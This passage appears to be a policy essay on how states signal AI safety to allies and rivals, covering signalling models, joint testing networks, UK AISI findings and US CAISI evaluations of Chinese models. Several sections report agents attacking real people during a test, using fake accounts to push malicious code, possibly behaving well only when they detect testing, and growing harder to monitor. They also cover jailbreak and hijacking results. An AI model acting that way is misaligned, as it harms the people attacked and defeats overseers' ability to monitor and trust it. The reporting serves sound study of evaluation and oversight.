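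A state could promise to warn any government, friendly or not, within a day if one of its own AI agents breaks into that government's networks by mistake. This could reassure both allies and rivals, because both fear such an accident and neither is worse off if the other gets a warning. A rival may doubt the promise, since the state's voters might not punish their government for failing to warn an adversary, but it has no reason to find the promise alarming.

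### Why an adversary might believe a promise to an ally

Trager (2015), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, studied a powerful state that promises to defend a weaker one, its protégé, against an adversary. The protector could make this promise without meaning to fight, so the adversary would normally ignore it. But the protégé hears it too and may make bolder demands, which makes war more likely. A protector that didn't mean to fight would then have to watch its protégé fight alone and probably lose. This gives it a reason not to make the promise unless it means it. Unlike audience costs, this mechanism works when the promise is made in private.

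In an invented example, the protégé holds 60% of a disputed territory, and the winner of a war would take all of it. The protégé would have a 10% chance of winning alone and a 70% chance with the protector's help. If it expects help, it demands 90% of the territory. There is an even chance that the adversary gives in or that it is resolute and refuses, which leads to war. The protector wants the protégé to hold as much territory as possible, and a protector that is willing to fight would lose 10 points by fighting.

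| | Promises nothing | Promises help |
|---|---|---|
| Protector that would fight | 60 | half of 90 + half of (70 − 10) = 75 |
| Protector that would not fight | 60 | half of 90 + half of 10 = 50 |

The protector that wouldn't fight does better by promising nothing, so the adversary can believe a promise when it hears one.

This depends on a real danger that the adversary will refuse. If the adversary had only a one-in-four chance of being resolute, an empty promise would be worth 70 on average, so nobody should believe it. More power can also make the protector less believable, because an empty promise would carry no risk if even a resolute adversary would give way.

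The protector and protégé must also want roughly the same thing. Trager points out that Britain might want Belgium to resist an invasion even if no British help were coming, because the invader could use Belgian territory to attack Britain. Britain would then have little to lose by falsely promising to help Belgium.

### From war to AI

Trager's model is about war, so applying it to AI is only an analogy. Suppose a state tells an ally that its model is safe, and the ally adopts the model or gives up building its own. If the claim is false, both the ally and the state suffer. A rival that sees what the ally has done could therefore conclude that the state believes its own claim.

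A rival can learn about the safety of a state's model from an ally's decision to adopt it only if the ally acted because of the state's safety claim. An ally with no strong model of its own may adopt the state's model whatever the safety report contains, because the model is cheap or because refusing would cause a diplomatic row.

The state must also stand to lose enough if the claim is false. Suppose the ally's business is worth 3 to the state, and a serious accident would cause it a loss of 10 through lost sales and leaked secrets. If the state knows the model has hidden failures, it still expects to gain by lying if the chance of such an accident is below 30%. A state whose armed forces share a network with the ally has a lot to lose, while one that only sells the ally an office assistant is closer to Britain's position in the Belgian example.

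A false claim could do more harm to an ally that gives up its own programme, because the ally then has nothing to fall back on. But the state would also have one less competitor, which might be worth another 4 to it. It would then gain from lying unless the chance of an accident was above 70%. That threshold would return to 30% only if an accident did the state more than twice as much harm.

The rival must also be able to see what the ally does. Trager shows that an adversary can learn from the protégé's behaviour even if it ignores what the protector tells it privately. A rival can read about a contract or a closed laboratory, but will find it much harder to learn whether the ally has kept its old system running as a backup, which would suggest that the ally doesn't quite trust the new one.

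Even if the ally's behaviour makes the state's safety claim believable, the rival learns only that the state trusts its model. In Trager's case, the adversary learns that the protector will fight, which can restrain it. A rival that mainly feared an accident could be reassured to learn that another state's models are under control, but one that feared a stronger opponent would worry more.

### Testing together

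An ally that has run its own tests doesn't have to take the other state's word. Ten governments and blocs set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes for this kind of work in November 2024. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

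The network ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The February exercise measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, says that Singapore, Japan and Britain led it and that every other member except the United States took part. The United States is also missing from July's list of participants.

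UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the July exercise, which tested AI agents. One part covered hacking skills. The other used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The safer of the two models passed at most about 57% of these tests in any language, and the other model at most about 35%. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the best pass rates reached about 99%.

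These figures are of little use to a ministry choosing a model, because the report identifies the models only as A to F. The institutes that ran the models must have known which was which, so members probably learned more from taking part than outsiders could from reading the report.

The participants were more interested in method than in scores. They found, for example, that the AI judges marking the agents' behaviour disagreed with human markers about 23% or 28% of the time, depending on the judge, and were usually more lenient. An ally that knows this can ask who marked the tests in a foreign safety report before relying on the result, although shared methods don't oblige anyone to report a failure.

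CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members changed the network's mandate and name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, and the new name omitted the word "safety". The July exercise had already put method ahead of results, so the change need not be read as a retreat.

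In February 2026 NIST announced that CAISI, the American centre, would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Other members presumably pursue their own interests there too, but an ally hoping for neutral science may have found the wording discouraging.

The network completed its first guide to good testing practice in 2026. Canada's institute also published an argument for being open about the purpose and methods of tests, except for dangerous details such as data on chemical weapons or ways around safeguards. The exception is sensible, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a detail was left out because it was dangerous or just because it was embarrassing.

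### Access that an ally can lose

Britain has gone further than joint exercises by testing the strongest American models before their release. This arrangement proved insecure in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which had gone on sale two days before the report.

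A senior US official told *Politico* that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. That explanation may have reassured Americans, but it also suggested to any rival that officials thought the models could find holes in American systems.

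The administration soon dropped the request. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's December report covers a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the institute tested before release, which shows that access did resume.

The interruption seems to have lasted less than three weeks, but an ally deciding whether to depend on American models would still notice it. Britain had built an institute with the skill to test those models, and one request from Washington stopped the supply. The effects may also reach other countries, because Britain has no findings to share on a model it can't test. AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and Britain and Germany announced in June that they would work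 together on AI safety.

### Bad news from a friend

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Ros Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position while it keeps Britain in touch with both the United States and China. AISI's reports on the July test incident and on monitoring suggest who gains and who loses when it publishes unflattering results about American models.

In October 2026 AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, a follow-up to its August notice about agents that had acted against real people. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that Mythos 5 often attacked even where it would say, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

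Anthropic had the most to lose. The trade press followed with headlines such as *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). But the company had prepared for this coverage and released its own critical study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, so it didn't look as if someone else had exposed the problem. It could also point out that AISI had found similar results in other companies' models.

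Newer models had behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models could tell that someone was testing them. Having both accounts was useful to an ally considering a newer model. The ally could feel safer about adopting it if training had improved, but if the models had only recognised the test, their good behaviour might not carry over to real use, such as in a hospital.

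AISI also hurt itself. In August it admitted that it had misconfigured some of the tasks, so that the agent wrongly believed it had to break the rules to succeed, and that it had been too slow to reconsider giving agents open internet access. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) shows that it resumed most of its testing only around the start of October.

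The institute gained some credit in return. *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports praise from the security expert Bruce Schneier. Alarming results may benefit an institute whose job is to find danger, but if it had only wanted to alarm people, it would have had little reason to explain how its own mistakes contributed.

The officials' stated reasons for the White House's request had nothing to do with the August notice seven weeks earlier. Later events don't suggest a punishment either, since AISI published its October findings less than two weeks after the reported reversal and went on to test Anthropic's next model.

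In December AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which found that several of the properties that let people oversee frontier models are weakening. The report warned developers of monitoring tools and governments that use AI agents. American companies lost some of their reputation for control, but no single firm has to take all the blame because the report describes a trend across models. AISI also tested one model under the code name DERWENT without disclosing who made it, perhaps because anonymity was a condition of access or because the model was not yet public.

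Chinese readers had the results within a day. The news site ifeng published a detailed summary, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which included awkward qualifications, such as that AISI had tested Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. Officials in Beijing have good reason to take such findings seriously, because AISI could lose its access by publishing criticism. A rival can therefore believe a British report that American models are hard to control more readily than an American claim that they are safe.

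It is less clear how a rival would use the information. It could look for the same weakness in its own models or try to exploit it in American ones. The benefit to other allies is simpler, because they now know they may hear about a problem with an American model from Britain even if the United States does not disclose it.

### A report with many governments behind it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has backing from a much wider group of governments. The series grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Twenty-nine countries, including China but not the United States, nominated experts to its advisory panel, as did the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations.

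The companies that reviewed the draft show the opposite pattern. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer.

A government doesn't endorse the report by nominating an expert to its panel. According to its disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, and the panel gave only technical feedback. The forewords by a British and an Indian minister are about as close as the report comes to an official endorsement. The report also has formal ties to Britain, since AISI staff did part of the secretariat's work and the Crown owns the copyright.

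The mixed panel still gives a distrustful reader some reassurance. China's nominee could object to a slanted claim before publication, and two senior advisers came from Tsinghua University in Beijing. But the writers had full discretion and used comments where they saw fit, so a rival can't assume that every listed government agreed with every sentence.

This weakness probably makes the report more informative. Suppose each of the 29 countries could veto any sentence, and each independently had a 5% chance of objecting to a given piece of bad news. Only about 23% of the bad news would remain. Approval by every government would make the remaining text stronger evidence, but there might be very little of it.

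Even without vetoes, the report is less specific than AISI's. It summarises existing research instead of presenting new tests, and recommends no policies. The 2026 edition also leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous one covered. Its list of recent developments mentions that "multiple AI companies" added safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, but doesn't name the companies. An ally can use the report to decide which risks to worry about, but would need another source to choose which model to buy.

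## Industrial prestige and published tests of a rival's models

A state that tests a rival's AI models can warn people about real dangers and promote its own industry in the same document, but each aim calls for a different emphasis. Suppose tests show that American and Chinese models both help with 90% of dangerous requests. That is alarming, but it doesn't raise either country's industrial prestige, because neither did better than the other. If the American models instead help with 1% of such requests and the Chinese models with 2%, both are fairly safe, but an American official can announce that Chinese models are twice as likely to fail.

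Because prestige depends on rank, a state seeking it will prefer comparisons to absolute results, and will look for the tests and opponents that make its lead look largest. Choosing which tests to publish after seeing the results is a big advantage. If two models are equally good and each of nine tests is effectively a coin toss, each side has a 91% chance of winning at least three, and could publish only those.

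Both sales and influence are at stake. Chatham House cites an estimate by the American investment firm A16Z that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. According to its *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), Beijing also wants to set the rules for AI use, and the quality of its latest models supports that ambition.

### DeepSeek and "American AI dominates"

In September 2025 CAISI, the US testing centre, published its first evaluation of Chinese models. It compared three models from DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more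 tasks.

DeepSeek also did badly on safety. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which malicious instructions try to divert an agent from its task. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents built on the American models. Any user would want to know this, but "12 times" could mean 60% against 5% or 6% against 0.5%, and a hospital would need to know which.

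In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company, but "foreign" also covers French and South Korean models. Lutnick's conclusion therefore went well beyond the evidence, in a way that benefits American sellers. The announcement also listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, although market share has nothing to do with safety. It then reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

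Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) noted that CAISI hadn't tested DeepSeek's new V3.2. The choice of American model for comparison probably matters more than that omission. In December 2025 CAISI published scores for V3.1 and three of the American models on eight benchmarks. V3.1 beat GPT-5 on none of them, Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss on six. Customers can download gpt-oss and run it themselves, as they can with DeepSeek's models, so many would see it as the obvious alternative. "Trailing far behind" fairly describes V3.1 compared with GPT-5, but not compared with gpt-oss, which was ahead only on the two hacking tests.

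The finding on cost also relied on a single comparison. CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. The article also quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the evaluation would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

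CAISI's December report covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, and the report's page has no statement from Lutnick. CAISI called the model the most capable from China so far, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. That description fits the results on Cybench, a hacking benchmark where both models scored 40%, better than those on CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, where Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. Kimi also scored 93.1% on a set of mathematics problems, slightly ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%.

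CAISI again reported on political content and market share, but this time it published no results from safeguard tests on jailbreaks or hijacking. It reported that Kimi agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English, and that people had downloaded the model less than 5% as often in its first month as gpt-oss.

### How far behind is eight months?

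On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

CAISI uses a method from school testing, with models in place of students and tasks in place of exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts the difference into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

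V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI identified the American model that V4 Pro most resembled, the eight-month-old GPT-5.

Most of the gap comes from three of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table:

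| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 41% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | no result | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 73% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 87% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 74% | 5 |
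| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 90% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 92% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 93% | 96% | 0 |

GPT-5.5 leads by an average of 35 points on the first three benchmarks and 4 points on the other six. DeepSeek hadn't reported results for any of the first three. CAISI built PortBench itself and hasn't published it, so outsiders can't check whether its tasks are fair. The ARC-AGI-2 set is also unpublished. V4 Pro's hacking score is estimated from a subset of the tasks.

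The weighting adds to their influence. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, regardless of how many benchmarks each contains, so the only abstract reasoning test in the table may count for as much as all three mathematics tests together.

CAISI has good reasons for these choices. A good score on published questions may show only that the developer trained its model on them. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not run nine tests and publish only the best three. But a state could still commit to tests that it expects its own models to do well on.

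GPT-5.4 mini's scores support CAISI's account. This small American model has almost the same profile as V4 Pro, with good results on the public tests and poor ones on PortBench and the hacking tasks. The simplest explanation is that the older tests are now too easy to separate good models from very good ones. V4 Pro is probably far behind GPT-5.5 on harder work, whether or not DeepSeek trained on the public questions.

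The estimate of eight months is less certain than the gap in ability, because it also depends on how fast the American frontier is advancing. A 400-point gap is eight months if the frontier gains 50 points a month, but only four if it gains 100.

For the cost comparison, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text for which AI companies bill. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. This rule removes the expensive American models that DeepSeek says it can match, so it tends to make the American side look cheap. Still, the two models had similar overall scores (749 and 800), and V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. CAISI had found the American model cheaper the year before, so it was evidently willing to publish this result even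 though it hurt American prestige.

### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the safeguard settings

Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, then about four months old.

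CAISI changed its tests after evaluating V4 Pro, so these figures don't show that China had since narrowed the gap by two months. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro had done worst. This probably made GLM-5.2 look closer to the frontier, so a state trying to exaggerate its lead would not have made this change. CAISI also ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

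CAISI called the safety results "mixed". None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits without an obviously malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. Z.ai hadn't reported any results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so even a Chinese customer could learn something about the model's safety from the American government's report.

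For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' filters but not their trained refusals. It switched the filters back on for the safeguard tests. Each choice is reasonable, since the first shows the most a model can do and the second shows what the public gets. But together they give the American models the more favorable setting in both sets of tests, and an ordinary customer can't buy a model that has both sets of scores.

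CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, because someone who downloaded the model might use it that way. CAISI warned that results from Z.ai's own service could differ, especially on safeguards. These details are in an appendix, which an analyst in Beijing is more likely to read than an official looking for a quotation is.

CAISI's joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with Britain's AISI, published on 23 July, shows how a ranking can distract from the danger. According to CAISI, Kimi K3 reached an average of step 17 in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If that rate held, ten more attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one could be harder to attack, but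 for a small business with weak security, it matters little that American models would do it more reliably.

### Who benefits from a large gap

A government that publishes estimates showing a large lead may come to rely on them. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates, including CAISI's, that put China well behind. Kimi K3 then beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena.

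Moonshot had also chosen its tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat the older Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on only 12. The results on Moonshot's chosen tests therefore supported a claim that Kimi K3 was close to the best American models, but not that it had overtaken all of them.

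Some Americans gain by making the rival look strong. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks warned that the United States could lose the race, while arguing for light regulation. According to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026), the Commerce Department maintained that America still led. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that said Chinese models performed near the frontier and called for an American alternative. A foreign reader who assumes that Washington always exaggerates its lead would misread both Sacks and the committee.

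Published estimates of the gap use different measures. In August Representative Ro Khanna put it at three to six months, and in late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it at up to nine months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. A 3% gap is compatible with an eight-month gap. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by three points or less on every mathematics test in the evaluation that put it eight months behind. A state will prefer percentages on easy tests if it wants to look close to the leader, and months if it wants to look far ahead.

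### How China responded

Neither the Chinese government nor the developers appear to have answered CAISI's figures point by point. Some of the public response was promotional. On 30 July 2026, 13 days after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) announced that the model ranked among the top open-source models in international tests. CAISI had reached much the same conclusion about the model but also described its weak safeguards.

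*Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), an August editorial in the state-run China Daily, also made a counter-accusation. Its headline accused Washington of blaming China while distilling Chinese models. Distilling means training one model on the outputs of another. The House report made the same charge against China, finding that much of the country's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models.

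Chinese commentary on another American report gives a better idea of how such reports are received in China. In September the news site Huxiu carried a translation of a study of Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Chinese introduction argued that talk of security threats was a way to lobby for suppressing China. The headline presented the study as a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing on two fronts. An American warning can therefore raise the prestige of Chinese AI within China, even among readers who reject the warning's claims about safety.

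### Missing reports on American models

CAISI has published much less about American models. In NIST's list of CAISI publications up to June 2026, the only separate tests of named American models date from 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute and ran the tests jointly with Britain. After it was renamed in June 2025, its separate reports on named models covered Chinese ones. It also continued to publish guidance on testing methods and released an account of its work with American developers.

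American models appear in the reports on Chinese ones as points of comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives nine capability scores each for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. A foreign government could therefore learn how good a restricted American model was at hacking from a report on a Chinese one. But readers can learn little about American weaknesses from these comparisons, because the reports mostly use the American models as the standard that the Chinese one fails to meet.

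CAISI evidently keeps testing American models without publishing the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two sources who said the testing continued. It adds that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AISI found and none that CAISI found.

CAISI may want to keep the companies' voluntary cooperation, so this difference doesn't prove that it is hiding bad results. Its instructions also treat the two countries differently. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan told it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models "as appropriate", especially on censorship and Communist Party talking points. Lutnick said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, in a statement quoted in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). An office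 told to evaluate Chinese models and enhance American innovation has a reason to publish the Chinese models' faults first.

### The 2026 dispute over publication

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Even this order opens with a claim to prestige, crediting America's world lead in AI partly to the country's refusal to burden the industry with regulation. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

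News of the pause on CAISI's public reports came a week later. Gizmodo named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind it. The stated background was concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave other agencies work that CAISI was already doing.

Republican senator Ted Budd objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help researchers and asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He also praised CAISI for publicly showing how Chinese models compare with American ones, and for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". His case for openness therefore rested partly on safety and partly on industrial prestige.

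Both assessments that CAISI published in July, despite the pause, were of Chinese models. This fits the prestige explanation, since the results were useful to American industry. It also fits the security explanation, because a government may want to keep the hacking abilities of its own companies' models secret while warning people about a model that anyone can download. But the GLM-5.2 assessment included scores for American models, which is hard to square with a desire for secrecy.

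In August, the Democrat Ro Khanna asked Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). He also pointed out that CAISI had lost two leaders within months. Collin Burns was removed after four days in April, and Chris Fall resigned in July. Budd and Khanna come from different parties and had different complaints, but both wanted CAISI to publish more about Chinese models, a request that carries little political risk for a member of Congress.

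Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, according to Transformer, because the department's duty to promote growth could conflict with safety. The options include the departments of Energy, State and War. A move could weaken the prestige motive, but Beijing would be unlikely to trust a testing office more if it were in the War Department.

### What Beijing can check and infer

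To rerun CAISI's public tests on an open-weight model, a Chinese laboratory needs to know the settings. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives the exact model version, the software that ran the model as an agent, the token limits and the wording of the mathematics prompt.

The laboratory shouldn't expect identical scores, even from an honest tester. CAISI's assessment put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with an error of 0.9 points, while its joint assessment with Britain two weeks later put it at 24%. A difference of two or three points therefore isn't evidence of cheating, although a 20-point difference would need an explanation.

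The American scores are harder to check because the public can't use the American models with their filters off. Outsiders also can't access PortBench or CAISI's tests for hijacking and for dangerous questions about hacking and biology. Beijing can therefore verify a Chinese model's scores on the public tests, but it has to trust CAISI about much of the American lead.

The choice of tests also shows what American officials want to know. CAISI measured hacking ability in all these reports. In 2025 it also published figures on the models' use of Communist Party talking points and on their downloads, which suggests concern about Chinese influence and market share. By mid-2026 it was publishing results on exploit development and sensitive biology instead. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that their American counterparts had become more worried about attacks that use open Chinese models.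 But staff changes could also explain the shift, and CAISI may still be measuring censorship without publishing the results.

Chinese developers can also use these reports as a free list of faults to fix. CAISI criticised DeepSeek's models in 2025 for being easy to hijack, and in 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried. Nothing shows that Z.ai was responding to CAISI, but a company that fixed the reported faults would make its model safer for all its customers, including American ones.

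## Different messages through different channels

A government that can't satisfy all its audiences with one report could tell each of them something different. It could tell voters that the country's AI industry is winning, confidentially warn a rival about a dangerous failure, and offer developing countries cheap models. This works best if each audience hears only its own message. In 2026 the United States and China both told different audiences different things about AI safety, and enough became public to compare the versions.

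### Private threats

Audience-cost theory implies that leaders should make their threats in public, because a leader who backs down from a private threat faces no punishment at home. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, pointed out that the threatened state has a domestic audience too. Its leader looks weak after giving in to a public threat, but may be able to give in to a private one unnoticed. A private threat is therefore less believable but easier to obey, and Kurizaki showed that it can be as effective as a public one.

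In an invented example, AI agents that a rival is testing keep straying into a state's networks. The state demands that the rival stop the tests and threatens to cut off its chip supply. The rival would lose 10 from stopping the tests and 20 from the chip cutoff. If it gave in publicly, it would also lose 6 at home.

| | Public threat | Private threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the threat is genuine | 100% | 60% |
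| Rival's expected loss if it refuses | 20 | 12 |
| Rival's loss if it gives in | 10 + 6 = 16 | 10 |

The rival gives in to either threat, although it knows the private one has a 40% chance of being a bluff. Kurizaki's example is the dispute over Alaska's border in the early 1900s, in which Theodore Roosevelt privately pressured Britain.

In AI safety, a private message to a rival is more likely to be a warning than a threat. A state that finds a dangerous flaw in a rival's model can publish the finding, as the American testing centre CAISI has done with Chinese models, or tell the rival privately. The developer may fix the flaw sooner if it doesn't have to admit that a foreign government found it. But a state that warns privately gives up the prestige of exposing a competitor's weakness, so private warnings may be rarer than their usefulness would suggest.

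### When a private message might leak

A government loses less by sending a message in secret, whether the message is honest or dishonest. In the earlier example, a government that was holding back its strongest model gained 3 if its rival believed this and slowed down too, but lost 4 at home if its voters heard about the delay. It wouldn't announce the delay publicly, but it would willingly tell the rival in private.

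A government that was secretly racing would send the same private message, because it would also gain 3 if the rival slowed down, so the rival learns nothing from a message sent through a perfectly secure channel.

A channel that sometimes leaks can work better. Suppose the racing government's supporters elected it to win the race and would be furious to read that it had promised restraint, so it would lose 20 if the promise leaked. Suppose also that any leak comes after the rival has slowed down.

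| Chance of a leak | Payoff to a government that is holding back | Payoff to a government that is racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 10% | 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 50% | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 10 = −7 |
| 90% | 3 − 3.6 = −0.6 | 3 − 18 = −15 |

If the chance of a leak is between 15% and 75%, a government will send the message only if it is really holding back, so the rival can believe it. Below 15%, a government will send the message whether or not it is holding back, and above 75% it won't send it in either case.

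The risk of a leak can make a private threat fail. In the example of the chip threat, the rival gives in because it expects to do so unnoticed. If there is a chance q that its retreat becomes public, it loses 10 + 6q on average by giving in and 12 by refusing, so it refuses when q is above one in three. A risk of exposure makes a message more credible when exposure mainly hurts liars, but here it hurts the side that has to make a concession.

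The chance of a leak also depends on the two governments' choices, because either can publish a private message on purpose. If a state privately admits a control failure, its rival could quote the admission in a later trade dispute. The rival may still keep quiet if it expects to need the channel itself or wants more admissions later.

### Allies who know that a rival is listening

Allies can't always keep their conversations secret either. *Subversive Conversations* (Antić, Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2025) studies two parties who want the same thing and have to pool what they know while an observer with different interests reads every message and can object to their decision. It finds that the two parties can often reach the decision they want by talking back and forth and revealing only as much as they need to.

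Suppose two allies are deciding whether to deploy an AI system. One knows whether the system passed a control test, and the other knows whether it is useful. Each answer is independently equally likely to be yes or no. The allies are somewhat careless and would deploy the system if at least one answer is yes. A rival reads their messages and will retaliate if they deploy the system and the rival thinks the chance that it passed the control test is below 40%.

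If the first ally speaks first, it may have to report that the system failed the control test. If the second ally then says the system is useful, the allies will want to deploy it, but the rival will know about the failure and retaliate.

The allies do better if the second ally speaks first. When it says the system is useful, they deploy it without discussing the control test. The rival knows only that the system had an even chance of passing, so it doesn't retaliate. When the second ally says the system isn't useful, the first ally reports the result of the control test, and they deploy the system only if it passed. The allies always get the decision they want, and one time in four they deploy a useful system that failed the control test.

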